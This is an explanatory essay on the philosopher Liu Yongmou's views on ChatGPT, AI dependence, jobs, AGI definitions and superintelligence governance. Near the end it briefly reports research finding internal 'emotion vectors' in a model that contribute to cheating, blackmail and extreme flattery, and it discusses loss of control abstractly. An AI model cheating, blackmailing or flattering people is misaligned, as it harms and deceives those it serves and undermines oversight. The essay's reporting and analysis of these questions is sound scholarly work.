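# Liu Yongmou on ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI

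## Who Liu Yongmou is and what he has written on large models

Liu Yongmou (刘永谋, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology. He is a professor and doctoral supervisor at the School of Philosophy of Renmin University of China in Beijing. His main subject is technical governance (技术治理), the running of society by scientific and technical methods and by experts in them. The nearest English word is technocracy. Peking University Press published his large book on the subject, 《技术治理通论》 (*General Theory of Technical Governance*), in 2023. He also wrote 《技术的反叛》 (*The Revolt of Technology*). China's National Social Science Fund supports his work on technical governance as a "major project", and the same grant funded three of his papers on AI.

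Before he wrote about ChatGPT, Liu had a theory of how far experts and machines should run things. Much of his writing on large models starts from that theory, so it comes first here.

### Technical governance

The example Liu works through in detail is the health code, the phone app through which Chinese authorities controlled movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Liu and Tan Taicheng (2023), in *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向*, a paper on digital governance, describe how it worked. The app collected four kinds of data:

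- identity details, such as name, ID number and phone number
- the day's temperature, symptoms and contacts with people at high risk
- the places the user had visited
- test results and vaccinations

Users scanned a code when they entered a shop or other venue, and the app sent a record of the visit to a server. When someone was found to be infected, the system used the scans to reconstruct that person's route and identify everyone who had been in the same place at the same time. The departments running the system then gave each of those people a risk status, which their phones showed as red, yellow or green. Nobody could travel without a valid code. Anyone the system flagged stayed at home until officials had reviewed their case.

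Liu and Tan think the app was worth having. Tracing contacts by hand took many staff and still could not keep up with such a mobile population, whereas the app let health agencies concentrate on the people most at risk. They also cite a survey in which more than nine in ten respondents wanted such tools to do more in health care, city management and travel. The survey dates from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so it doesn't show how people felt after three years of codes.

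Liu and Tan also describe what went wrong. Some local departments broke the rules when using the codes. Others extended the idea to a "civility code" and a "teacher-ethics code", both of which caused controversy. Some people forged the app's moving display to get past checkpoints. Liu and Tan call this counter-governance (反治理), meaning resistance from below that those in charge have to understand, tolerate and keep within bounds. Liu uses a separate term, pseudo technical governance (伪技术治理), for cases where officials pursue money or power in the name of science.

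He calls his own position limited technical governance. In defining it in *General Theory of Technical Governance*, he accepts that technology raises efficiency in certain fields and on certain problems. He wants governments to use technical means first, and as much as they can, where those means benefit society, but he values them as tools for efficiency, not as truth. In his view, governing by science has limits because science does, and society must control technocrats as well as use them.

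In practice, he and Tan argue, officials need an algorithm's best forecast but can never base a decision on it alone, because it leaves out conditions that nobody measured. An official who leaves the decision to a machine can also blame the machine afterwards. Experts have their own interests and often know little outside their field, so the law should bind them as it binds officials. The models are not neutral either. Liu and Tan recount a study of the pandemic in Britain, where the government at first treated epidemic modelling as speculative and the public distrusted it. The press and public accepted the models' results as reasons for government intervention only after public anxiety had grown and experts had revised the models.

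Liu does not fix the exact limit in advance but leaves it to critical weighing (审度), the case-by-case examination of a technology and the claims made for it. The one general rule he and Tan offer is that governance deals with people as groups, or as a statistical population, and that steering the exact behaviour of individuals risks becoming manipulation. Their main example, the health code, fits this rule poorly because it gave each individual a colour, and they do not resolve the tension. They accept that digital governance carries a risk of totalitarianism but deny that it must lead there.

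### Large models, and what ChatGPT changed in China

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Yuan Yulin, a linguist at the University of Macau, explains how it works in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵* (2024). The model first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A component called attention then updates each word's numbers with information from the other words. In "The box would not go through the door because it was too wide", for example, the numbers for "it" must include information from "box" for the sentence to make sense. Further layers, called feed-forward networks, process the result, and the model predicts the next word. It adds that word to the text and repeats the process, so it writes a whole essay one word at a time.

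ChatGPT is a chat program built on such a model. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Chen Yongwei (2023), in *超越 ChatGPT*, contrasts generative AI with the older "analytical AI". Chinese officials and scholars mostly use the term AI-generated content, or AIGC, which strictly means the output but often refers to the technology too. In *The Impact of AIGC on Human Intelligence* (2024), Liu and Wu place AIGC third in a series, after content made by professionals and content made by ordinary users, and see it as the start of automated knowledge production.

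OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Chen's account, it had a million users within five days and more than a hundred million in under two months. Chinese scholars took it up at once. Wuhan University Library (2024) found 335 papers on AIGC from 2022 and 3,188 from 2023 in CNKI, the main Chinese scholarly database, after several years with no marked growth. In Web of Science, an international database, the numbers had been climbing all along. The library saw a surge in both Chinese and foreign journals in 2023 and inferred from the timing that ChatGPT had something to do with it. That seems right, though the count doesn't separate serious studies from papers that only borrowed a fashionable word.

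Philosophers joined the debate and quickly disagreed. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023) that opinion was polarised between those who saw ChatGPT as a tool that would empower everyone and those who saw it as an opaque machine prone to bias and fabrication. He asked whether humans were strengthening themselves or dethroning themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

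In October 2025 the platform Mana published an essay by Liu in Arabic, *أخلاقيات التكنولوجيا* ("The Ethics of Technology"). He wrote that economists, lawyers and media scholars, who had far more money and influence, were now working on questions that used to belong to philosophers of technology, and that the philosophers had begun to worry about losing their jobs. He argued that they should learn how the technology works and make recommendations that someone could carry out, doing "fieldwork" with engineers, policymakers and the public. He opposed rejecting technology wholesale in the manner of Martin Heidegger. Generative AI would keep developing whatever philosophers thought of it, he argued, and the useful question was how to steer it.

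### His texts from 2023 to 2026

Liu's writing on large models grew out of work on AI in general. In the first 2023 issue of the journal *Youth Exploration*, he and Peng Jiafeng asked how "AI unemployment" would affect young people and how to respond. In the third issue of *Morality and Civilization* that year, he and Tan asked how scholars should study the ethics of algorithms. Liu later summarised that paper as distinguishing three approaches: a normative one, which sets ethical standards for AI; a structural one, which looks at how a system is built and what it does; and a critical one, which begins in philosophical reflection and usually finds fault. Liu thinks China needs a mixture of these approaches.

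Liu alone wrote the essay that Mana translated, and he wrote it before the date on the Arabic version. He refers in it to the paper in *Morality and Civilization* as recent, which puts the Chinese original at about the middle of 2023. The essay reads like a conference talk, and in it Liu replies to colleagues by name. He asks whether people can control technologies such as generative AI. His answer, which he calls a choice theory, is that control depends on whether people have the will for it and on what they are prepared to give up. His example is the smartphone, which people could put down if they were ready to give up the pleasure of using it.

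Liu and Tan published their paper on digital governance in the *Journal of Engineering Studies* in August 2023, as part of a column of philosophical reflections on the period after the pandemic. ChatGPT is a secondary subject, which they describe as the newest force pushing digital governance forward, with consequences for employment. They also ask what should guide officials who use such tools.

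The power struggle inside OpenAI in November 2023 prompted Liu to write "What is 'AI Alignment'? And is it Necessary?" for *Social Sciences Weekly*, probably that winter. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values. *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a post by an AI practitioner who blogs as minogame, includes GPT-4's summary of the piece. According to that summary, Liu doubts that there is any settled set of values to align a machine with, and he fears that people may end up adapting to machines. A machine's summary is weak evidence of Liu's wording or emphasis, so this piece can carry less weight than the others. The blogger liked the piece on the whole but complained that Liu had no consistent definition of alignment. Later in 2024, Liu made much the same complaint about talk of artificial general intelligence.

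Liu published more on the subject in 2024 than in any other year. On 20 April the journal *Studies on Science Popularization* published the AIGC essay in a special section on generative AI and popular science. He wrote it with Wu Mingwei, also of Renmin University. They ask whether relying on AI will make people less intelligent, and what science education could do about it.

The same year he and Elena Seredkina, of Perm National Research Polytechnic University in Russia, edited a special issue of *Technology and Language*, a journal based in St Petersburg. The call for papers opened with the question "Must we mean what we say?" and asked who can take responsibility for text that a machine has produced. In *Chat GPT and the Voices of Reason, Responsibility, and Regulation*, their introduction to the six articles, Seredkina and Liu compare a session with ChatGPT to a Socratic dialogue. Socrates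 questioned people so that they would form their own judgments. They write that ChatGPT aims at answers that sound plausible, and they call its exchange with a user "interactive data processing". They also note how far the models had come since 2022 and wonder whether philosophers should see in AI a new form of rationality. Seredkina is the first author, and the comparison between human and human–machine dialogue draws on an earlier paper of hers, so the ideas in the introduction may not all be Liu's.

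Liu alone wrote *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of Artificial General Intelligence"), which appeared in the ninth 2024 issue of *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态), a journal of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Liu (2024) asks what engineers, promoters and humanists each mean by the term, and what policymakers should make of the disagreement.

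The essays Liu wrote alone, on choice and on AGI, are the best guide to his own views. The joint papers are a less certain guide, though the AIGC essay is more reliable than the others because he is its first author.

The Chinese debate changed again in early 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released cheap, freely available models that rivalled American ones. Wang (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, reports that web portals, cloud platforms and government systems in China soon connected to them, and calls the effect a mass education in AI on an unprecedented scale. No dated text by Liu on DeepSeek or AI agents has been found, nor any interview or press quotation about large models, and the 2025 Arabic translation only repeats his views from 2023. He may well have written or spoken on these subjects since, but his datable views are from 2023 and 2024 and concern ChatGPT and its rivals of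 those years.

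## Reliance on AI, human ability and work

Liu discusses how generative AI affects its users most fully in the AIGC essay of April 2024. Liu and Wu begin with automated knowledge production, which they say takes away the advantage many content creators had from their skills. They say the public then starts to fear that AI will produce a generation of "useless people" (无用之人) and that human intelligence will decline.

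### Where the fear comes from

Liu and Wu trace this fear to the way humans evolved alongside their tools. They rely heavily on Friedrich Engels, who held that labour made the human being. In his account, people who worked together needed to talk, and labour and language turned an ape's brain into a human one. With better brains, people made better tools and took on harder work, which developed their brains further. Liu and Wu also draw on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler for the idea that the human body has stopped evolving and that evolution continues in technology, which is therefore a prosthesis as well as a tool.

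If labour produced intelligence, a machine that takes over labour seems to threaten intelligence. Liu and Wu write that AI frees people from heavy work and lets them enjoy life more, but also brings on a kind of "AI dependence syndrome" (AI依赖综合征), their name for over-reliance on AI. They see this syndrome as the reason people are both infatuated with a technology that seems like magic and afraid of it.

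They don't justify the word "syndrome", because they list no symptoms and offer no way to tell a dependent user from a heavy one. The term is also hard to reconcile with Liu's own choice theory of 2023.

The evolutionary argument is weaker still. Liu and Wu write that labour changed people's muscles and bones and that their descendants inherited the changes. They suggest that worsening eyesight could be inherited too, since shortsightedness is partly genetic. But children do not inherit bodily changes that their parents acquired through use or disuse, and shortsightedness has spread within a few generations, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. Each generation does teach the next, so if AI lowers human ability, it will probably do so through schooling and habit, and within years. Liu and Wu also look to schooling for the remedy.

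### What they assert and what they leave open

Liu and Wu say it is too early to establish scientifically how AIGC will affect human intelligence. They also doubt one piece of evidence that intelligence was already declining. In 2004 Richard Lynn and Marian Van Court reported that average IQ in the United States had risen by about 3 points a decade from 1932 to 1978 but by only 1.7 points between 1978 and 1995, and warned that it might start to fall. Liu and Wu reply that IQ may be a poor measure of intelligence, and that there is no evidence Americans were less inventive in the later period. They could have added that Lynn and Van Court's paper was about fertility and the supposed effect of who has children, so it is not evidence about technology.

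Elsewhere they are less careful. They state all of the following as fact, without data:

- AIGC is wearing away the advantage of skilled content creators.
- Life in surroundings that machines regulate is making human bodies degenerate.
- Many people have lost the habit of reading and cannot concentrate for long, because electronic entertainment has changed them.
- AI pictures lack a "soul", meaning the feelings, beliefs and experience that a human painter puts into a work.
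- Quite a few students have used false results from ChatGPT in papers and published them without proper checks.

In the same issue of the journal, Duan Weiwen and Yu Meng (2024) take a rival view of art. Their article on lifelong creativity, *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养*, treats generative AI as a relatively independent creator. They point out that leading models had scored in the top 1% of human responses on standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. But Liu and Wu's complaint is about "aura", Walter Benjamin's term for the presence of a unique object with a history behind it, and a test score can't show whether a picture has that. The score matters more for Liu and Wu's claim about creators' livelihoods, because a customer who needs an illustration may not care about aura.

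### What later experiments found

Liu and Wu had little experimental evidence available in early 2024. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues have since supplied some of the best, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey over four mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. One group practised with only their books and notes. Another used a chat program based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third used a tutoring version that had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

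During practice, pupils with the plain chat program scored 48% higher than those with books and without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain program scored 17% lower than the book group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. Pupils had often used the plain program to get answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

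Whether this is a decline in ability depends on whether one measures the person alone or the person with the tool. Liu and Wu, following Stiegler, say that what evolves is the human together with the tool. On that view, the pupils improved, and the exam tested only part of what had improved. The British philosopher Andy Clark likewise holds that a mind can extend into its tools. But Zhang Jiaxin (2025) reports in *“认知卸载”，人类大脑会陷入舒适区吗*, a newspaper article on how people hand mental work to machines, that Clark worries that extending the mind into generative AI makes people fragile, since they could lose much of their ability in a power cut. Liu and Wu never say whether they mean the intelligence of the person alone or of the person with the machine, though their concern for education suggests the person alone. That seems the right measure for a pupil, who has to know some mathematics to notice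 when the machine is wrong.

The evidence for adults is weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar, Lev Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Their effort had also shifted from doing a task to checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work. This is close to a passage Liu and Wu quote from Karl Marx, in which the spinning machine left the worker's hand only the job of correcting its mistakes. But these are self-reports, and someone may check less because the AI is reliable at that particular task.

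*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study from the MIT Media Lab by Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025), drew much more attention. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

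The Chinese press soon reported the study. Liu Xia (2025), in *AI化身“助手”，人类学习能力会变弱吗？*, presented it alongside a warning from Zishan Khan, an American child psychiatrist, that more and more teenagers were becoming dependent on AI and that the brain networks they need for memory and coping with stress would weaken. The recordings show only that people's brains worked less hard on an essay when a machine was doing much of the writing, which is unsurprising. The sample was small, and the recordings do not show the effects Khan described.

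Bastani's pupils failed to learn something new, but neither experiment shows people losing an ability they already had. Liu and Wu were right in 2024 that nobody could yet judge AI's effect on human intelligence in general, and that is still true. But there is good evidence that pupils learn less when they can ask AI for the answer.

### Using AI to cure reliance on AI

Liu and Wu's remedy is to use AIGC to raise the public's scientific literacy (科学素质). They propose a mechanism for reviewing AIGC and three educational measures.

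One is personalised science learning. In a public library, for example, the system would choose science books and plan the reading based on what a reader already knows, wants to learn and finds interesting. It would help the reader understand the books quickly and adjust the plan to the reader's feedback.

Liu and Wu also propose using AI to fill gaps in science teaching. They cite research showing that young people's scientific literacy differs widely between city and countryside and between regions, and that it differs between boys and girls in some places and age groups. They argue that AI could serve for years as a "teacher" in poorer areas and train the human teachers there, and that virtual laboratories would cost less than real ones.

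Liu and Wu also want to draw young people into science activities. In a survey they cite, only 10.4% had taken part three or more times. They call for more hands-on work offline, close to nature and in groups, with debates as well as lectures. AI would produce the materials and fit the activities to the participants.

Liu and Wu do not answer the obvious objection that their proposal means more use of AI, when over-reliance on AI was the problem. Bastani's tutor gives the idea some support, since it helped pupils practise without lowering their exam results. But pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who used books, and it avoided the harm only because its designers had made it withhold answers, a condition Liu and Wu do not set.

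This objection applies most strongly to the library scheme, because readers learn a good deal by choosing books and working out hard passages, and the machine would do much of both. Zhang describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which volunteers who used ChatGPT wrote shorter texts with fewer facts than volunteers who used a search engine. The researchers' explanation was that the AI had put the information together for the volunteers. Personalisation may add to the problem. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) name personalised responses as one of the features through which ChatGPT fosters dependence, but their paper is a call for research, not an experiment.

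The case for AI teaching in poorer areas is stronger. If a school has no science teacher, depending on a machine is much less of a worry than learning no science. Still, AI teaching would address unequal schooling and do nothing to reduce dependence. It could even create a new inequality if rural pupils have only the machine while city pupils also have a teacher who notices when they are copying.

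The case for the science activities is the strongest, because the young people do the experiments and arguing themselves. AI mostly helps the organisers, and the activities would probably bring much of the benefit without it.

Liu and Wu also count on people understanding AI better, so that they neither worship nor reject it. That should help people deal with false answers, but it may help less with dependence, since Bastani's pupils could not tell that they had learned less. Regular tests without AI would show them this, and including some would improve Liu and Wu's programme.

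### False content, study and research

Liu and Wu accept the use of AI in research. They note that scientists already use it to collect data, build models and draw charts, and they expect research without it to fall behind. But they fear that handing everything over to AI would make people mentally lazy. They also fear that a flood of poor AI output will pollute human knowledge, until people stop caring about the difference between fact and invention. They call this "AIGC superstition" (AIGC迷信).

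They support this with two studies that differ on how capable ChatGPT was. Debby Cotton and colleagues warned that students using ChatGPT could hand in better work than their classmates, that teachers could no longer judge students' real level, and that cheating would devalue degrees. Simon Frieder and colleagues tested ChatGPT on advanced mathematics and joked that anyone hoping to pass a university exam would do better to copy from a classmate. In 2023, ChatGPT could have been good enough to cheat with in some subjects but too weak to rely on in others.

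The mathematical finding is now out of date, because the models of 2026 do research-level mathematics. This weakens Liu and Wu's warning about errors, at least in fields where someone can check the answer, but strengthens their warning about dependence, because students have far more reason than in 2024 to let AI do their work.

In June 2024 Seredkina and Liu gave another reason for distrust. They wrote that ChatGPT bases its answers on the most common statements, whereas history shows that only a few people possess the truth and that their contemporaries often reject original ideas. A model could therefore repeat popular errors and biases. This worry is fair for new ideas but less convincing for a school pupil's ordinary questions, where the common answer in books is usually correct. Developers also train models further on human ratings and on problems with known answers, which makes the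 models less likely to merely repeat common statements.

Seredkina and Liu do see a use for language models in study. They discuss an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the writings of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers, including experts, could not always tell its answers from Dennett's. Seredkina and Liu compare the model to an interactive textbook, which is useful for preparing for tests but is not a source of new philosophy. They leave open whether a language model could teach critical thinking to beginners. Anna Kartasheva, a contributor to their special issue, is more hopeful. She sees talking to a model as a way of talking to oneself, which can help people put their ideas into words.

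### Jobs

On jobs, Liu and Wu assert only that content creators are losing their advantage. They attribute the fear of "useless people" to others, who they think have misread Marx. They argue that Marx described machines taking over workers' skill but blamed capitalism, not the machines, so AI's effect on workers depends on social choices and institutions that people can change. They don't specify which choices or institutions, or discuss wages, retraining or who should own the machines. No text by Liu on employment from after April 2024 has been found.

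He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, studied how generative AI affected hiring, using advertisements from Chinese online job sites in 2022 and 2023. They treated ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment and compared changes in hiring between occupations more and less exposed to the technology. The number of advertisements fell markedly more for routine occupations than for non-routine ones. The effect was mainly on routine office and mental work, but it also reached non-routine jobs that consist of analysing and processing information. It was stronger for posts that required no experience. Advertised wages and competition for jobs both rose, more so for non-routine work.

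This fits Liu and Wu's claim about lost advantage better than the fear of general uselessness, since employers offered more for the jobs that remained. The result for posts that require no experience is worrying because beginners often learn a trade by doing its routine parts. If those posts disappear, people lose a way to become skilled. That would be a modern example of the link between labour and intelligence that Liu and Wu took from Engels, and a more plausible one than inherited shortsightedness.

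He and Li's dates are a reason for some caution. China began to lift its Covid controls within days of ChatGPT's release, and the reopening may have changed hiring in some occupations more than in others. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so many employers there may have made little direct use of it in those months.

Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) add detail to Liu and Wu's point about institutions in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of research on AI, employment and inequality. Li and Wang argue that AI's effect on inequality depends not only on institutions and markets but also on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces or assists, what skills workers have and how firms reorganise. They want researchers to look more closely at how that reorganisation affects young people and workers in entry-level jobs.

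## General intelligence, consciousness and autonomy

The fear of "useless people" would be much harder to dismiss if a machine could do every kind of mental work. Liu's 2024 essay in *Philosophical Trends* is about such a machine, an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He approaches AGI through the ways people talk about it, which he sorts into technical, promotional and humanistic kinds.

Technical talk is supposed to define AGI and establish how to recognise it, but Liu complains that it has produced no consistent definition or measure. Promotional talk sells AGI to society. Liu thinks it exaggerates and has caused problems, though he also credits it with helping new technology and the AI industry to grow. Humanistic talk uses forecasts of what AGI might bring as a method of criticism, to bring out technical and social risks. Liu wants policymakers to weigh all three before they act.

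The same people often do all three at once. An executive who says that AGI is five years away is making a forecast, raising money and perhaps issuing a warning. Humanistic talk also has a weakness, because it often takes its forecasts from the promoters. A critic who warns that AGI will take every job has accepted the promoters' forecast and presented it as a warning.

### The nominalist dilemma

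Liu says that technical talk about AGI is in a "nominalist predicament" (唯名论困境), in which engineers use the same term but don't agree on what it refers to. Nominalism is the philosophical view that general words are only names, with no shared nature behind them.

Mitchell (2024) noted the same problem in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writing in March of that year that AI researchers were still arguing over whether the term meant "anything coherent at all", while large companies and governments were already making decisions based on it. The proposed tests also varied. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It also describes the later "coffee test", in which a machine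 has to go into a stranger's home and make coffee. A program without a robotic body would fail that test even if it wrote flawless software.

Two more recent definitions conflict more seriously. One is by Liu Wei, of the School of Artificial Intelligence at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who published *通用人工智能的现实困境* (2024), on the practical difficulties of AGI, in the same issue as Liu Yongmou's essay. He gives AGI three features:

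- It can complete an unlimited range of tasks, where present systems have a limited set that people defined for them.
- It finds tasks for itself in the situation it is in.
- Its own values drive it, and it does not just respond to data.

The other definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is that AGI matches the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

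A program that equaled such an adult on every test, but did nothing until asked and had no values of its own, would be AGI under Hendrycks's definition but would fail two of Liu Wei's three criteria. More experiments would not settle the matter, because the two sides could agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

The choice of name also affects how dangerous AGI sounds. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, who works on AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls AGI an information-processing tool near or at the human level. He describes superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect, as a lifelike entity with its own consciousness. Liu Wei's AGI, which has its own tasks and values, is much closer to Zeng's superintelligence. Two officials could therefore agree to "promote AGI" when one means a tool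 and the other means an independent agent.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the missing measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities based on decades of test results. They took ten broad areas from it, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted human tests to measure AI systems in each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, where 100% would mean AGI. The results were "jagged": the models did well on tasks that needed a lot of knowledge and badly on some basic functions, above all storing new long-term memories.

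A measure of AGI is therefore possible, so Liu's complaint needs narrowing to the lack of agreement on which one to use. Hendrycks's test covers thinking but not physical skill, so it doesn't include the coffee task. It also leaves out Liu Wei's second and third features. People who do well in one area of mental ability tend to do well in others, so a person's total score is a partial guide to each separate score. For a machine with jagged abilities, the total is much less informative and the separate scores are more useful. GPT-5 is also an old model now, so its score is no guide to the systems of late 2026.

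The dilemma Liu finds in technical discussions also arises among his fellow philosophers. In the same issue of the journal, Yan Hongxiu, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that the "general" in AGI had to include practical intelligence such as common sense, and that designers should consider human biological nature as a whole. This is a third definition, stricter in some ways than Hendrycks's and different from Liu Wei's.

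The argument over AGI has continued as machines have improved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova describes a panel on which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in *Nature* that it already has, because current AI can do many of the clever things people do and is not confined to one kind of problem. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same, and doubts that theirs is a good question. Liu's 2024 diagnosis fits this exchange well.

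### Can large models get there?

Liu Wei doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. He lists three obstacles: inadequate mathematical and physical tools; technical, biological and social bottlenecks; and the mismatch between facts and values. He thinks data, algorithms, computing power and knowledge make up only part of intelligence. He distinguishes calculation (计算), which follows formal rules in a closed setting, from a more strategic reckoning (谋算), in which people use the same resources flexibly and purposefully in an open setting. Machines can only calculate. He expects progress to come from systems that combine people, machines and their surroundings.

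Duan Weiwen, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is much more hopeful in *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (2024), an essay on the road to AGI and the plasticity of human intelligence. He thinks large models have opened that road and that AGI has become a goal people can keep getting closer to. He calls these models a mirror of human intelligence and argues that they can reflect the structure of the world and give insight into human behaviour because they combine so much of what people have written and done. He would like philosophers to worry less about AI harming or confining humanity and to think more about how it could help people become more adaptable.

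Duan and Liu Wei are again disagreeing partly about definitions. Duan can point to steady gains in what models do, and Liu Wei can reply that none of these gains amounts to choosing a task for one's own reasons. But Liu Wei also makes a testable claim, that machines work only in closed settings.

The strongest evidence of progress is in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

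This is weak evidence against Liu Wei's claim, though, because mathematics is a very closed setting, where the rules are fixed and experts can check every step. He could accept the result and still doubt that the same model would cope where nobody has set the rules.

But the result makes his distinction between calculation and reckoning harder to apply. A system that finds something mathematicians had missed for decades is using its knowledge flexibly, at least within mathematics. Duan's forecast that machines would keep getting closer has held up.

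### How far the promoters exaggerated

In a talk at the Shanghai Forum on 26 April 2025, Liu dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy by technology firms that faced few policy restrictions, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025).

That now looks wrong as a judgment on the technology. In 2024, a company's promise to settle a well-known Erdős conjecture within two years would have looked like exaggerated promotion. Promotion may even have helped make some of its own claims true by bringing in money for computers and research. Liu's admission that promotion helped the industry grow supports this.

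The charge of exaggeration still holds for the way promoters use the word "general". The word encourages people to assume that a system able to settle an old question in mathematics can also do an office analyst's job. But the uneven scores that Hendrycks and colleagues found show that a model can be strong in one area and weak in another. Anyone deciding whether to replace a team with a model should look at tests of that team's work, because success in mathematics is very little evidence of how well the model would do it.

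### Consciousness and understanding

No dated text has been found in which Liu says whether large models are conscious, understand what they produce or act on their own. The closest passage on understanding is in the 2024 introduction he wrote with Seredkina, which describes a chat with ChatGPT as data processing aimed at plausible answers. This suggests that they saw no understanding in ChatGPT, but they were contrasting the chat with Socratic dialogue, and the comparison was largely Seredkina's.

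On consciousness, Liu focuses on the people who talk about it. In the Shanghai talk he said that AI that resembles human beings too closely spreads anxiety and terror. In *The Super Concerns of Super Governance*, Liu and Wang (2026) ask what use the idea of superintelligence has in "AI awakening discourse", meaning talk of machines waking up, which a philosopher can study without deciding whether any machine has done so.

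The evidence gives Liu no reason to say that a current model is conscious. *人工智能意识前沿* (2026), ShanghaiTech University's survey of research on AI consciousness, found no firm proof that current models have phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it feels like to be one. The survey also reports that Anthropic's researchers found 171 "emotion vectors" inside a model. These are patterns in its internal numbers that correspond to emotions and affect what it does, and they can contribute to cheating, blackmail and extreme flattery. A pattern that works like fear need not involve any feeling of fear, though this may make little difference to a person being blackmailed.

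Autonomy is a separate question from feeling. At the same forum, the philosopher Sven Bernecker argued that a superintelligence could become autonomous in its thinking. He took his account of autonomy from Immanuel Kant, for whom it starts with thinking for oneself, moves on to considering other people's points of view, and returns to reflecting on one's own. Bernecker thought a machine might do all of this by using its own principles to solve problems. But loss of control depends on whether a machine acts without permission, which is different from whether it thinks independently.

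### Loss of control

Liu takes the danger seriously, but he describes it differently from most people who warn about superintelligence. In Shanghai he called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". He said that relying on AGI's computing power to solve existing problems was "like extinguishing fire with gunpowder", because AGI was itself an unsolved problem.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is a marketing ploy, since a slogan alone would not be dangerous. Liu probably thinks that the promise of AGI is false but that trying to fulfil it is dangerous. A powerful system that nobody properly understood could do great harm if people relied on it to run an economy, whether or not it was AGI.

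In their 2026 paper, Liu and Wang develop this worry by giving two reasons against "super governance", which they define as the rule of a whole society by a superintelligence. First, they argue that the social simulator, the technology for modelling society on which such rule would depend, cannot tell the actual state of society from the ideal one, and that no set of mathematical functions can fully capture human behaviour and its constraints. For example, records might show that many parents leave work when they have a child, but not whether those parents wanted to leave or whether a good society would have made it easier to stay. Second, they argue that super governance would make people's bodies and minds far more like machines, which is a harsher version of Liu's fear about dependence.

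The argument about the simulator has a gap. Liu and Wang define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in all respects. People can at least sometimes distinguish how things are from how they ought to be, so a machine that couldn't would not be superintelligent by this definition. Either superintelligence is impossible or it would not have the flaw they describe. Their point is much stronger as an objection to handing government over to the flawed systems people can actually build.

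They would probably accept some of this, because their case doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving. They treat it as an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately pure picture to compare real cases against, and use it as a negative example. This applies the humanistic talk of the 2024 essay. Such talk can show what would be wrong with rule by machines, but not how likely people are to lose control of a machine.

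Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, rejects this approach. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), published in the same journal issue as Liu and Wang's paper, he grants that media stories about superintelligence can do harm. But he argues that scholars who dwell on superintelligence as rhetoric or entertainment misdirect the debate, because it is a future stage of existing AI. He does not prove that this stage will come. He had made a more practical case in *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), which he launched at the Shanghai forum. The report calls superintelligence an increasingly pressing reality. It lists Liu as a co-publisher, so he took part in the project, but this does not mean he accepts its thesis.

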